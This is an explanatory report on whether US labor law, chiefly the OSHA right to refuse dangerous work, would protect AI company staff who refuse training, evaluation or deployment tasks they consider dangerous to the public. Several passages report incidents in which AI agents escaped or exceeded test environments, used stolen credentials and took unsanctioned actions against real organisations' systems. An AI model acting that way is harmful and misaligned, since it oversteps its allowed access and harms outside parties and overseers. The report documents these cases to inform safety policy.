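# Refusing Dangerous Work: Labor Law as a Precedent for AI Researchers

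## Why some AI staff want a right to refuse work

In labor law, a right to refuse protects workers from punishment for declining a particular task while staying in the job. The best-known American version is a regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. It covers workers who face death or serious injury on the job, such as a roofer without a harness. Since 2024, some of the people who build artificial intelligence have voiced a different fear, that the systems they work on could harm the public. Can a company dismiss an employee for declining to work on an AI system she thinks is dangerous?

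In the United States, employers can by default fire workers who refuse an assignment. Various statutes make exceptions, mostly for other industries and other kinds of danger, and whether any of them covers AI work depends on its exact wording.

A fair number of AI staff now hold views that could lead them to refuse work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned over the risks of the technology in September 2026, and employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then met in group chats and at private dinners to discuss organizing. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on accounts from a dozen of these employees, six of whom said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist. Many of the executives agree that the technology is risky. But Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public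 within a year, Chinese competitors are close behind, and the companies worry that agreeing to slow down together would breach antitrust law. An employee who refuses a task may well have a manager who shares her worry but has orders to go ahead.

### At-will employment and retaliation

At-will employment is the default rule in the United States. An employer may dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the law does not forbid the actual reason, and the worker may leave just as freely. Montana is the only state that requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. A contract can override the rule, and union agreements commonly allow dismissal only for just cause, but few AI staff in the United States have a union agreement. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that 1.3 percent of workers in professional and technical services belong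 to a union, compared with 6 percent across the private sector.

Under this rule, an order to start a training run is like any other instruction. The company may dismiss an employee who refuses it, however good her reasons, unless a law protects her refusal.

Retaliation is dismissing, demoting, disciplining or otherwise punishing an employee for an act the law protects, such as reporting securities fraud to the government. An employee who claims retaliation generally has to show that she did something protected, that her employer knew about it, and that the employer punished her for it. Employers rarely admit the motive, so she usually has to argue from the timing of the punishment and from what managers said or wrote.

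OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He suspects that the real reason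 was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

These public statements do not establish who is right. Because the three were at-will employees, OpenAI owed them no written explanation. Even if Korbak could prove the motive he suspects, he would need a law that protects the kind of warning he gave.

### Four responses to a dangerous assignment

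An employee who thinks an assignment is dangerous can disclose the danger, refuse the task, strike or resign. Under American law, protection for one of these responses does not automatically extend to the others.

Most whistleblower law concerns disclosure, which means passing information about a danger or wrongdoing to a manager, a regulator or the public. An employee can disclose a danger and go on doing the work that causes it.

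Refusing work means declining a particular task while keeping the job. Some workers refuse because they think the task will cause harm. Others practice conscientious refusal, which means they believe it is wrong to take part whether or not anyone can prove the danger. Either way, the manager can give the task to a colleague, so refusal is weaker than stop-work authority, a rule in some workplaces that lets any worker halt the operation.

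A strike is a joint refusal to work, usually to press a demand. US labor law protects employees from punishment for acting together over their working conditions, which lawyers call protected concerted activity. A strike over what the company's product might do to people outside the company does not fit that description well.

A worker needs no legal protection to resign, because at-will employment lets her leave whenever she likes. But she then gives up her salary, her access to the systems that worry her, and often shares in the company.

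In practice, people combine these responses, which can leave them without legal protection. Suppose an engineer emails her company's safety committee on Monday to say that a training run is dangerous, declines to start the run on Tuesday, and loses her job on Wednesday. Even if a law protects the email, the company will say it dismissed her for refusing to start the run. She then has no claim unless she can show that the email was the real cause or find a law that also protects the refusal.

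### What training, evaluating and deploying involve

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Engineers train the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text while a program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages of training reward it for completing tasks well. A large training run uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Research scientists choose the data and the method, and engineers write the code, launch and monitor the run, and restart it when hardware fails. Nobody can predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do.

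Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves. To test for dangerous abilities, staff give the model tasks that resemble the danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and often switch off its usual refusals to see its full ability. They do this inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Companies use their own evaluation teams and outside organizations such as METR. Testing is itself risky because the evaluators may be running a capable model when it is least restrained.

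Deploying a model means putting it into use in a chat product, through an interface that other firms build on, or inside the company. Product engineers prepare the release, and safety staff review the evaluation results and add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. A senior employee or committee then approves the release. Afterward the company can still change the filters or withdraw the model, but it can't recall the copies if it has published the weights.

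### The three cases

This report uses three hypothetical employees, one for each kind of work, to compare laws that are worded very differently. All three work at will for a private American company and have no union agreement.

The trainer is a research engineer at a company about to train its largest model so far. Her manager tells her to launch the run. She thinks the safeguards are inadequate because a competent thief could copy the weights, and the company has no reliable way to notice if the model begins to deceive its overseers. If she is right, the harm is probably months or years away, and she can only loosely describe the events that would lead to it.

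The evaluator measures how well AI models can hack. His manager tells him to test an AI agent (a model that can run commands and pursue a goal over many steps by itself) on a setup that he thinks is not sealed off from the internet. His fear is much more specific than the trainer's, and a colleague could check it by inspecting the network. If he is right, the agent could break into a stranger's computers the same day.

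Something close to his case has happened. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in search of information that would help them finish a task. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that report. They do not consider an employee who had refused to run the test.

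The deployer is a safety lead who must approve a model before the company releases it. Senior managers tell her to approve one that she thinks would help people without laboratory training make a pathogen. Her colleagues have read the same test results and disagree about them. She fears that the release could lead to a great many deaths, although a stranger would have to commit a serious crime to cause them.

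The company breaks no law in any of the three cases. A worker who refuses to commit a crime has a much stronger claim, because courts in many states let her sue if her employer dismisses her for it. The assumption that the company breaks no law is also realistic. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. It adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold judge that even in this case it is highly uncertain whether the company has acted unlawfully, and that an employee fired for confidentially telling the government would have doubtful legal recourse. The deployer's position is weaker still, because her company has told no lies and she has declined a task rather than reported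 anything to the government.

All three employees hold what lawyers call a reasonable belief, meaning that the worker actually believes it and a reasonable person with the same knowledge could too, even if it proves mistaken. They fear danger to the public, and none of them faces a greater risk at work than anyone else does.

### From a right to warn to a right to refuse

The complaint that the law overlooks dangers that break no law became prominent in 2024, starting with departing employees. In May, news broke that OpenAI was pressing people who left to sign very broad agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had declined to sign, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Kokotajlo's public account set off the conversations that led to an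 open letter, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that outsiders depend on employees for information about the risks of AI systems, because the companies know a good deal about those risks but have only weak duties to share what they know. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it deals mainly with lawbreaking, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

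They asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not retaliate against critics by interfering with their shares or other earned benefits. They would set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

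All of these protect speech, so they would protect the trainer if she warned the board but not if she refused to launch the run. The group may have left out a right to refuse work because of who its members were. Eight of the thirteen had already left their companies and had no assignments to refuse, and four of the five current employees withheld their names.

The law on disclosure has since moved a little toward what the signatories wanted. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, California's whistleblower statute covered only reports of lawbreaking. The state has since adopted SB 53, an AI safety law that, according to Sayidali and colleagues, protects warnings about catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That would probably cover the deployer's fear but not the evaluator's. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress,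 would cover disclosures of lawful dangers below that threshold.

Google DeepMind workers in London who want a union have demanded an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

AI staff have good reasons to want a right to refuse work as well as protection for disclosure. An evaluator who warns a regulator about a test may still have to start it the next day, and regulators seldom act that quickly. Bullock and Arnold also worry that too broad a whistleblower law would let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Refusing work avoids that problem because it reveals no confidential information.

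The argument against such a right is that a company can hardly operate if any employee may decline lawful work because of a prediction. Bullock and Arnold accept, "for better or worse," that even the bill they support would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. The trainer's fear comes closest to that description, and an employer would say that refusing work should require stronger grounds than reporting a concern, because a refusal disrupts the work directly.

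It is also unclear how much legal protection matters to people who are so hard to replace. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, argues in the case of strikes that companies are already averse to firing dozens of good AI researchers at once, whatever the law allows, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars. That may be true when dozens act together, but OpenAI's October dismissals suggest that it is not true for three, and the trainer, the evaluator and the deployer are each acting alone.

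## How the OSHA right to refuse works

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm employees, and to follow the Labor Department's safety standards. OSHA, part of the department, inspects workplaces and penalizes employers that violate these requirements.

The Act contains no express right to refuse a dangerous task. That right comes from a regulation that the Labor Department issued in 1973 and the Supreme Court upheld in 1980. It applies only when a worker meets five conditions, and even then he depends on the government to sue on his behalf.

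### What the 1970 Act provides

A worker who believes a hazard threatens physical harm can ask OSHA in writing to inspect. The agency gives priority to reports of imminent danger, meaning a danger likely to cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work* (Fluegel, 1979) states that OSHA's manual at the time required staff to inspect within 24 hours of such a report, except in extraordinary circumstances.

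An inspector who confirms the danger can ask the employer to move people out of the area and can recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order, but he can't close the operation himself. If the Secretary has no good reason for not seeking the order, the worker may ask a court to make the Secretary act.

Section 11(c) prohibits employers from firing or otherwise discriminating against employees for filing a complaint, testifying, or exercising "any right afforded by this Act" (Department of Labor, *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*). OSHA also protects workers who complain about safety directly to their employer.

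The Act leaves open whether a worker has to do the dangerous job while he waits for the inspector. Damon Keith, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, illustrated the problem with hypothetical workers in *Marshall v. Whirlpool Corporation* (1979). One leaves a hazard to phone OSHA and ask for an immediate inspection, and his employer can't lawfully fire him for it. Another makes the same call but then stays away from the hazard until the inspector comes. Without a right to refuse, his employer apparently could fire him, although he faces the same danger.

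### The five conditions

The Labor Department dealt with this problem in a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). The general rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019), is that employees have no right to "walk off the job because of potential unsafe conditions," since they can normally ask the employer to fix the problem or ask OSHA to inspect. Paragraph (b)(2) makes an exception for an employee who must choose between declining a task and "subjecting himself to serious injury or death." The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

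OSHA's investigators divide the exception into five conditions, which Garrahan (2016) explained in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memorandum to the agency's regional offices. Garrahan, who headed OSHA's whistleblower directorate, wrote it because investigators kept getting the refusal rule wrong. In fiscal 2014, about 22 percent of the cases that came before the Labor Department's internal review bodies involved a possible mistake about the rule.

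The worker must have a reasonable apprehension of death or serious injury, which under the regulation means that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would conclude that there is "a real danger of death or serious injury." The worker can meet this standard and still turn out to be wrong. OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about how immediate the danger must be. Garrahan told investigators that the risk need not be "imminent," but OSHA's public advice page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, tells workers that they must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists.

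The regulation also describes a worker who refuses "to expose himself" to the hazard. Workers can request an inspection because of a danger to fellow employees, but the refusal rule has no equivalent wording. One of Garrahan's examples comes close to testing whether danger to other people can justify a refusal. A man assigned to a large machine with many blind spots asked for a checker to help him avoid hitting pedestrians or coworkers. The company refused because none of the other operators used one, and he left the site. OSHA eventually dismissed his complaint, finding that he had no reasonable apprehension of death or serious injury. Garrahan criticizes the investigation on a separate point and does not explain that finding, so the example doesn't settle the question. According to OSHA's summary of refusal rights, Congress did include danger to the public in some transport laws, such as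 those for seamen and truck drivers.

The refusal must be in good faith, which OSHA explains as meaning that the worker must genuinely believe the danger exists. A worker who cites a hazard he doesn't believe in, say to get out of an unpleasant shift, has no protection even if the hazard turns out to be real.

The right applies only if the worker has no reasonable alternative to refusing. Investigators ask whether the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same task more safely. OSHA advises workers to ask for other work when they raise the hazard. If the employer offers safe work and the worker turns it down, the worker's claim will probably fail.

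There must also be "insufficient time, due to the urgency of the situation," to remove the danger through ordinary enforcement. Garrahan found that investigators had been dismissing complaints only because the worker had never called OSHA. She reminded them that the Supreme Court had interpreted this condition to mean that the worker had too little time to tell OSHA about the danger. Investigators should therefore find out whether the worker called and, if not, whether he reasonably could have.

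All her examples involve hazards that appeared with the assignment or during it. A man who handled waste with high levels of lead arrived to find that his employer had issued jumpsuits in a different material, which he reasonably believed did not meet OSHA's rules. A laborer refused to drive a forklift that he said he had never learned to use, and lost his job about ten minutes later. A pipefitter stopped welding when a power failure left the building dark. None of them had enough warning to call OSHA first. A worker who learns on Monday about a hazard in Thursday's task is in a much weaker position, because he has three days to call. The regulation is less clear if an inspector comes and finds nothing wrong, or if nobody comes. Under OSHA's summary, the time condition is met if an inspection has already taken place, but the worker would still have to show that his fear was reasonable.

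Finally, the worker must have asked the employer to correct the hazard, without success. The regulation requires this only "where possible," which excuses a worker who had no chance to ask.

A worker who meets these conditions can still lose protection by leaving the workplace. Auchter (1983), then head of OSHA, explained this in a letter to Daniel Sweigart, who had complained about a water hazard at the drug company Parke-Davis and whose case OSHA had declined to take up. Auchter wrote that the law would in all probability have protected Sweigart if he had stayed at work after reporting the hazard and then been fired for refusing to expose himself to it. But Sweigart had left work for the rest of his shift, and Auchter wrote that nothing in the rule allowed an employee to leave in order to file a complaint.

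That is hard to reconcile with what Keith wrote four years earlier. In one of his hypotheticals, a worker who can't reach OSHA by phone drives off to find an inspector and brings him back to the site. Keith thought the employer clearly could not lawfully fire the worker. The difference may be that this worker came back. OSHA now advises workers, more cautiously, to tell the employer that they won't do the task until someone corrects the hazard, and to stay at the worksite until the employer orders them to leave.

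### *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*

The case that established the rule began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where 13 miles of overhead conveyors carried parts. The company had hung a steel mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch anything that fell. Maintenance workers had to step onto the mesh to pick up fallen parts and replace the paper that caught dripping grease.

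According to Keith, several workers had fallen partly through the older, thinner panels, and at least one had dropped to the floor and survived. Maintenance workers often complained to their foremen, without result. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Whirlpool had started fitting stronger panels the year before, and after the death it ordered employees to clean the screen without walking on it. A quarter of the panels were still of the less reinforced mesh in early 1975, according to *Whirlpool Corp* (1979), a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations.

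Two men who regularly worked on the screen told the company that many dangerous areas remained. When they got no response, they asked the plant's safety director for the phone number of the local OSHA office. He gave it to them, hinted that they should watch what they were doing, and took down their names and clock numbers. At 11 the next night, managers ordered both men onto the screen. They refused, citing the company's own instruction not to step on it, and received written reprimands for insubordination. Keith noted that the trial judge would have to determine whether an OSHA inspector was available at that hour.

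The Secretary of Labor sued on the men's behalf. The trial judge found that Whirlpool had violated the regulation, but he denied any remedy because he thought the regulation was invalid. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit also held the regulation invalid in *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Co.* (1977).

Both courts relied on Congress's rejection of two proposals in 1970. An early House bill would have let workers stay away from certain toxic substances and still receive full pay, which opponents attacked as "strike with pay." A Senate bill would have let OSHA order a dangerous operation to stop for up to 72 hours without going to court. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the regulation gave each employee a power that Congress had deliberately withheld from trained inspectors, and that a worker who abused it could cripple a business.

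Keith, writing for the Sixth Circuit, thought both proposals were too different from the regulation to show what Congress wanted. The toxic-substances clause would have applied only if the government had found the substance toxic and the employer had failed to act for sixty days, and its opponents objected to the pay. The shutdown power would have let an inspector close a plant and force the employer to act, whereas a worker who refuses a task can't order any changes. A court must later agree that his fear was reasonable, and he loses his pay if there is no other work for him. Keith added that federal labor law already protected employees who walked out together over unsafe conditions, and that Congress knew it.

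The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Sixth Circuit in 1980. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), a review of the Court's labor decisions, summarizes Justice Potter Stewart's reasoning. The Act does not mention a right to refuse unsafe work, but Congress had meant to prevent injuries and to make employers remove dangers, so the Secretary could find the right implied in the law. The Court also said that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work, so an employer may send a protected worker home unpaid, as long as it doesn't use the loss of pay to punish him.

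Keith relied heavily on the tradition of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, but left earlier decisions in place. The 1973 rule is probably safe because the Court upheld it directly. The Labor Department would have a harder time defending a new regulation that read a wider right to refuse into the Act.

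### From refusal to remedy

A worker has 30 days from the punishment to complain to OSHA. He or his representative can file the complaint in any form. OSHA may excuse a late complaint if, for example, the employer concealed the reason for a dismissal or misled the worker about it. Pursuing a union grievance or filing with a different agency first does not excuse a late complaint.

OSHA then screens the complaint. If it accepts the case, it gives the employer the worker's name and asks for a response, which the worker may rebut. An investigator collects evidence and interviews witnesses. If OSHA dismisses the case, the worker has 15 days to ask the whistleblower directorate for a review, according to OSHA's outline of the process. The Act sets a 90-day target for a decision, but the department does not treat it as binding.

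The department applies a but-for test, which is met if the employer would not have punished the worker had he not engaged in protected activity. Employers accused of firing a worker for a refusal often say they fired him for insubordination. Garrahan told investigators to check whether this explanation is a pretext and to look at everything else the worker did before the punishment.

Most refusals follow a complaint, and the complaint is much easier to protect. Garrahan describes a laborer whose hands became infected after a staffing agency gave him the wrong protective equipment for handling solid waste. He reported the problem, reported it again when the agency sent him back to the same site, and was then fired for insubordination. OSHA dismissed the case. Garrahan thought the laborer's refusal was probably unprotected, but that his repeated reports were protected and the investigator should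 have pursued them.

If OSHA finds that the employer retaliated, the case goes to the Labor Department's lawyers. Under the Act, the Secretary "shall bring an action" in federal court, but in practice the department's Solicitor decides whether to sue, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* (2026). Auchter's letter to Sweigart cited a similar judgment by the department's lawyers about whether they could litigate his complaint. If the department sues and wins, the court can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay and can grant any other appropriate relief.

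The worker can't bring the case himself. Several later laws let employees, including truck and rail workers, move a slow case into court on their own. In fiscal 2023, 15 complainants under the railroad safety law did so. OSHA's published figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 list no such cases under the OSH Act.

Over those six years OSHA found merit in 105 of the 12,957 retaliation cases it decided under the Act, or less than 1 percent. The figures for fiscal 2023 follow.

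| Outcome, fiscal 2023 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | 12 | 0.4% |
| Settled | 675 | 25.1% |
| Dismissed | 1,550 | 57.7% |
| Withdrawn | 451 | 16.8% |

These figures cover every kind of retaliation complaint under the Act, and OSHA does not publish a success rate for refusals alone. Counting settlements along with merit findings makes the record look better for workers, since employers have reason to settle cases they expect to lose. But the published totals don't show what the workers received. The figures also leave out complaints that OSHA closed at the screening stage. Garrahan reports that OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal 2014 because the refusal was unprotected, and 138 in fiscal 2015. She warns that staff often screened out refusals without documenting the facts they needed to judge them.

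Auditors have found wider problems in OSHA's whistleblower program. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*, the Labor Department's inspector general examined cases from the year to October 2009 under three laws, including section 11(c), and found that about 80 percent of investigations fell short on at least one of eight essential elements. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2020) later called for action on staff vacancies and uneven caseloads, and warned that delay can hurt workers financially and weaken the evidence they need. Conn Maciel Carey, which advises employers, reports that the program's full-time staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. Over the same period, new cases under all the laws the program enforces rose from 3,243 to 3,352, or from about 22 per employee to 29.

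### California's broader rule

States can run their own workplace safety programs, and some protect refusals more generously. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is the most relevant here. Section 6311 of the state's Labor Code forbids an employer to lay off or discharge an employee for refusing work that would violate a safety law or standard, if the violation would create a real and apparent hazard to the employee or to fellow employees.

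A California worker does not have to show that the hazard threatened death or serious injury, or that there was no time to call an inspector. Danger to coworkers also counts, and a worker whose employer unlawfully fires him can sue for lost wages himself. The state rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires a violation, while OSHA's regulation requires only a dangerous condition. But a breach of the employer's general duty to provide a safe workplace counts as a violation, so a worker does not always need to cite a specific standard.

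## The OSHA conditions applied to AI work

The federal refusal rule and California's version both cover hazards to people at work. The trainer, the evaluator and the deployer fear for people elsewhere, which alone would probably defeat all three claims under the federal rule. The other conditions still matter because they pose different problems for each employee, and because some people who work on AI do face dangers that the rule covers.

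### Whose danger counts

OSHA tells workers that the right to refuse applies where "you would be exposed to the hazard." When the Supreme Court upheld the regulation behind this right in *Whirlpool*, Justice Stewart wrote that it only lets employees avoid conditions they believe pose "grave dangers to their own safety." It gives them no power to make the employer fix the hazard or to clear other people out of the area.

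Neither the trainer nor the evaluator has a dangerous condition to avoid. She launches her run from a desk, and he could watch an agent break into a stranger's computers without risk to himself.

The deployer could say that she is in danger too, since a pathogen made with the model's help might kill her along with everyone else. The trainer might say the same about a model that escapes human control. *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) is a difficulty for both arguments. In that case, the Supreme Court put on hold OSHA's rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Court accepted that the virus was a risk in many workplaces. But according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the opinion, people did not face that risk simply because they were at work, since the virus spread almost anywhere they gathered. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the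 Court held that the Act lets the Labor Department "set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures."

That case was about OSHA's power to issue standards, so it doesn't settle what a worker may refuse. But the court would not let OSHA treat an actual pandemic as a general workplace hazard, so it is unlikely to let the deployer treat a possible pandemic as one.

Section 11(c) protects complaints more broadly than refusals. It covers employees who exercise their rights "on behalf of himself or others," and OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* applies this even to concerns about people who work for another company. One of its examples is a chemical manufacturer's toxicologist who objects that a label leaves out required information about a hazardous chemical. Like the deployer, she worries about what a product will do after it leaves the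 building, but her concern is for employees who will handle the chemical at work. She has also only voiced a concern, as have the other people in OSHA's examples. If she refused to do a task, she would have to meet all five conditions.

### How serious the danger is, and how soon

A reasonable person in the worker's position would have to agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury. OSHA's guidance is unclear on whether the danger must also be imminent, but Stewart described the worker as facing "an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury."

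The trainer has the most trouble here, because she expects harm months or years from now and can't say exactly how it would come about. Her best argument borrows from OSHA's treatment of poisons. According to OSHA's *Imminent Danger*, a page that explains the term to workers, the harm from a health hazard "does not have to happen immediately," as long as the exposure will shorten life or substantially reduce a person's physical or mental efficiency. A worker who breathes in a carcinogen today may fall ill in twenty years, when it is too late to refuse. Launching a training run commits people to harm less firmly than that exposure does, because a company can normally stop the run halfway, or finish it and keep the model locked up. The trainer would do better to rely on the risk of theft, because nobody can get the weights back once a thief has copied them.

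Before the summer of 2026, an employer might have called the evaluator's fear speculative too, but that is much harder to do now. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reports that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) adds that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. The evaluator suspects almost exactly the same problem in his own setup. Only one of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real.

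The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity test 122 times between July 25 and July 28. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped, and it had also switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* still described their behavior as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations."

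An employer's lawyer would point out that Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs. But the evaluator's fear is about this particular test, which he has a specific reason to think is not sealed off, and a court would judge that fear by what he knew about the test.

The incidents help the evaluator show that harm could begin on the day of the test, but not that anyone could die. AISI said that the agents' most serious attempts failed and that the incident caused no real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Anthropic reported unauthorized access, which is serious for the affected organization but is not a bodily injury. To meet the condition, the evaluator would need some reason to think that the agent could reach, for example, a hospital's systems or a power grid.

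The deployer fears a harm as serious as any OSHA deals with, but it might take months to occur and would require a stranger to commit a crime. Her colleagues also disagree with her about the test results, though disagreement alone doesn't defeat a claim. In *Whirlpool*, the maintenance superintendent told the two men that he didn't share their view of the screen, and their foreman walked on part of the supporting frame just before ordering them to work there. The trial judge still found the danger real. But a man had fallen to his death through that screen twelve days earlier, and the deployer has no such evidence.

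The regulation's wording also makes her disagreement with colleagues more damaging. In the sense used for the three cases, a belief can be reasonable if a reasonable person could hold it, but the regulation requires that a reasonable person "would conclude" that the danger is real. When well-informed people looking at the same results are split, it is hard to say that a reasonable person would agree with her.

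### Whether there is an inspector to call

OSHA can act fairly quickly on an ordinary hazard. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, OSHA's offices are to inspect a reported imminent danger the same day if they can, and no later than the next. If the inspector confirms the danger and the employer will not remove it, the inspector can get permission to post a notice. The inspector then tells employees that they may refuse to work in the area, while the agency considers seeking a federal court order.

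The AI employees would not get that far. Under the complaints chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a complaint must concern a hazard within the agency's jurisdiction, and a formal complaint must state that employees face potential harm in the workplace. The trainer can't truthfully write that about the theft of model weights, and the deployer can't write it about a pathogen that a stranger might make.

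The trainer could argue that she automatically meets the condition that there be too little time for ordinary enforcement, because no agency can order her company to improve its safeguards, however long she waits. Her employer would answer that the regulation requires the lack of time to be "due to the urgency of the situation," and that the lack of a regulator isn't urgency.

The employer's reading fits the regulation better. Stewart explained the right to refuse as a supplement to the Act's inspections and court orders, for the rare occasions when a worker can't wait for them. That explanation assumes the government could have dealt with the hazard if it had known in time. If the right also applied where the government had no power over the hazard, employees would in effect be deciding safety questions that the law left open.

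OSHA now describes the condition a little more broadly, as too little time for federal or state OSHA "or another agency" to inspect. For a dangerous AI test, the obvious choice would be an institute that specializes in testing models. But AISI, the best-known example, gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements, as Country News notes. It is also British, and an evaluator in California can't call it in to inspect his employer's network.

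If an agency with real powers did exist, the trainer and the deployer would probably fail this condition, because companies plan large training runs and releases far enough ahead to leave plenty of time to call. But the evaluator might learn about the test only that morning. He would not lose his protection by calling first. Virgil Deemer, one of the men in *Whirlpool*, spoke to an OSHA official about the screen the day before he refused to step onto it.

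### Whether reassignment is enough

A worker must also have no reasonable alternative, which OSHA now words as "no reasonable, safe alternative assignment." This condition makes sense when the worker himself is in danger. If Whirlpool had sent Deemer to repair a motor instead, he would have been safe, and the law would have had no reason to let him refuse.

Reassignment does not protect the strangers in the AI cases. The company can move the evaluator to another project and have a colleague run the same test that afternoon. The agent is just as likely to reach the outside world, but the evaluator now has safe work and will probably lose his claim if he refuses it. This may satisfy an employee who only wants no part in the test, but not one who wants to prevent the harm. The deployer's position is particularly awkward because approving releases is her job. Her company could offer her other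 duties and ask another senior manager to sign.

Investigators also ask whether the worker could easily have done the same task more safely. The evaluator has a stronger case here, because he can propose that someone check the network before the test starts. AISI did considerably more after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluation work about two months after reporting the incident. If a body whose purpose is testing models could wait that long, a company would struggle to argue that the evaluator's request for a network check was unreasonable.

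An evaluator's employer may not be able to fix the test environment by itself. Irregular, a private firm, supplied the environment in Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI said in August that the same kind of misconfiguration had let its own models reach the internet when Irregular tested them. Irregular told OpenAI that it had since added safeguards. An evaluator whose manager has to ask a supplier for a correction may wait longer for it, but the regulation requires him only to ask his employer.

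In an ordinary case, asking for a correction also gives the worker some protection, because section 11(c) covers the request even if it doesn't cover the refusal. But a request to secure model weights or delay a release is not a complaint about occupational safety, so a trainer who made one, refused to work and lost her job could find that the Act protected neither the request nor the refusal.

### AI work that could meet the test

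The rule does apply to people whose AI work puts them in physical danger, and laboratory staff are the clearest example. To test whether a model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, evaluators can ask volunteers to try laboratory procedures with and without its help. A careful designer would use harmless organisms, so there would be no dangerous work to refuse. But suppose a technician has to handle a dangerous organism to prepare the samples, and she finds that morning that the ventilated cabinet meant to contain it is broken. She asks for a repair, and her manager tells her to carry on. No other cabinet is free, and he offers her no other work.

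She meets every condition. She would be the one inhaling the organism, a serious infection is a real prospect, and she has had no time to get an inspector. She might not feel ill for a week, but that doesn't matter given how OSHA treats health hazards. *NFIB* would not hurt her either, because the Court cited researchers who work with the COVID-19 virus as an example of people OSHA could still protect.

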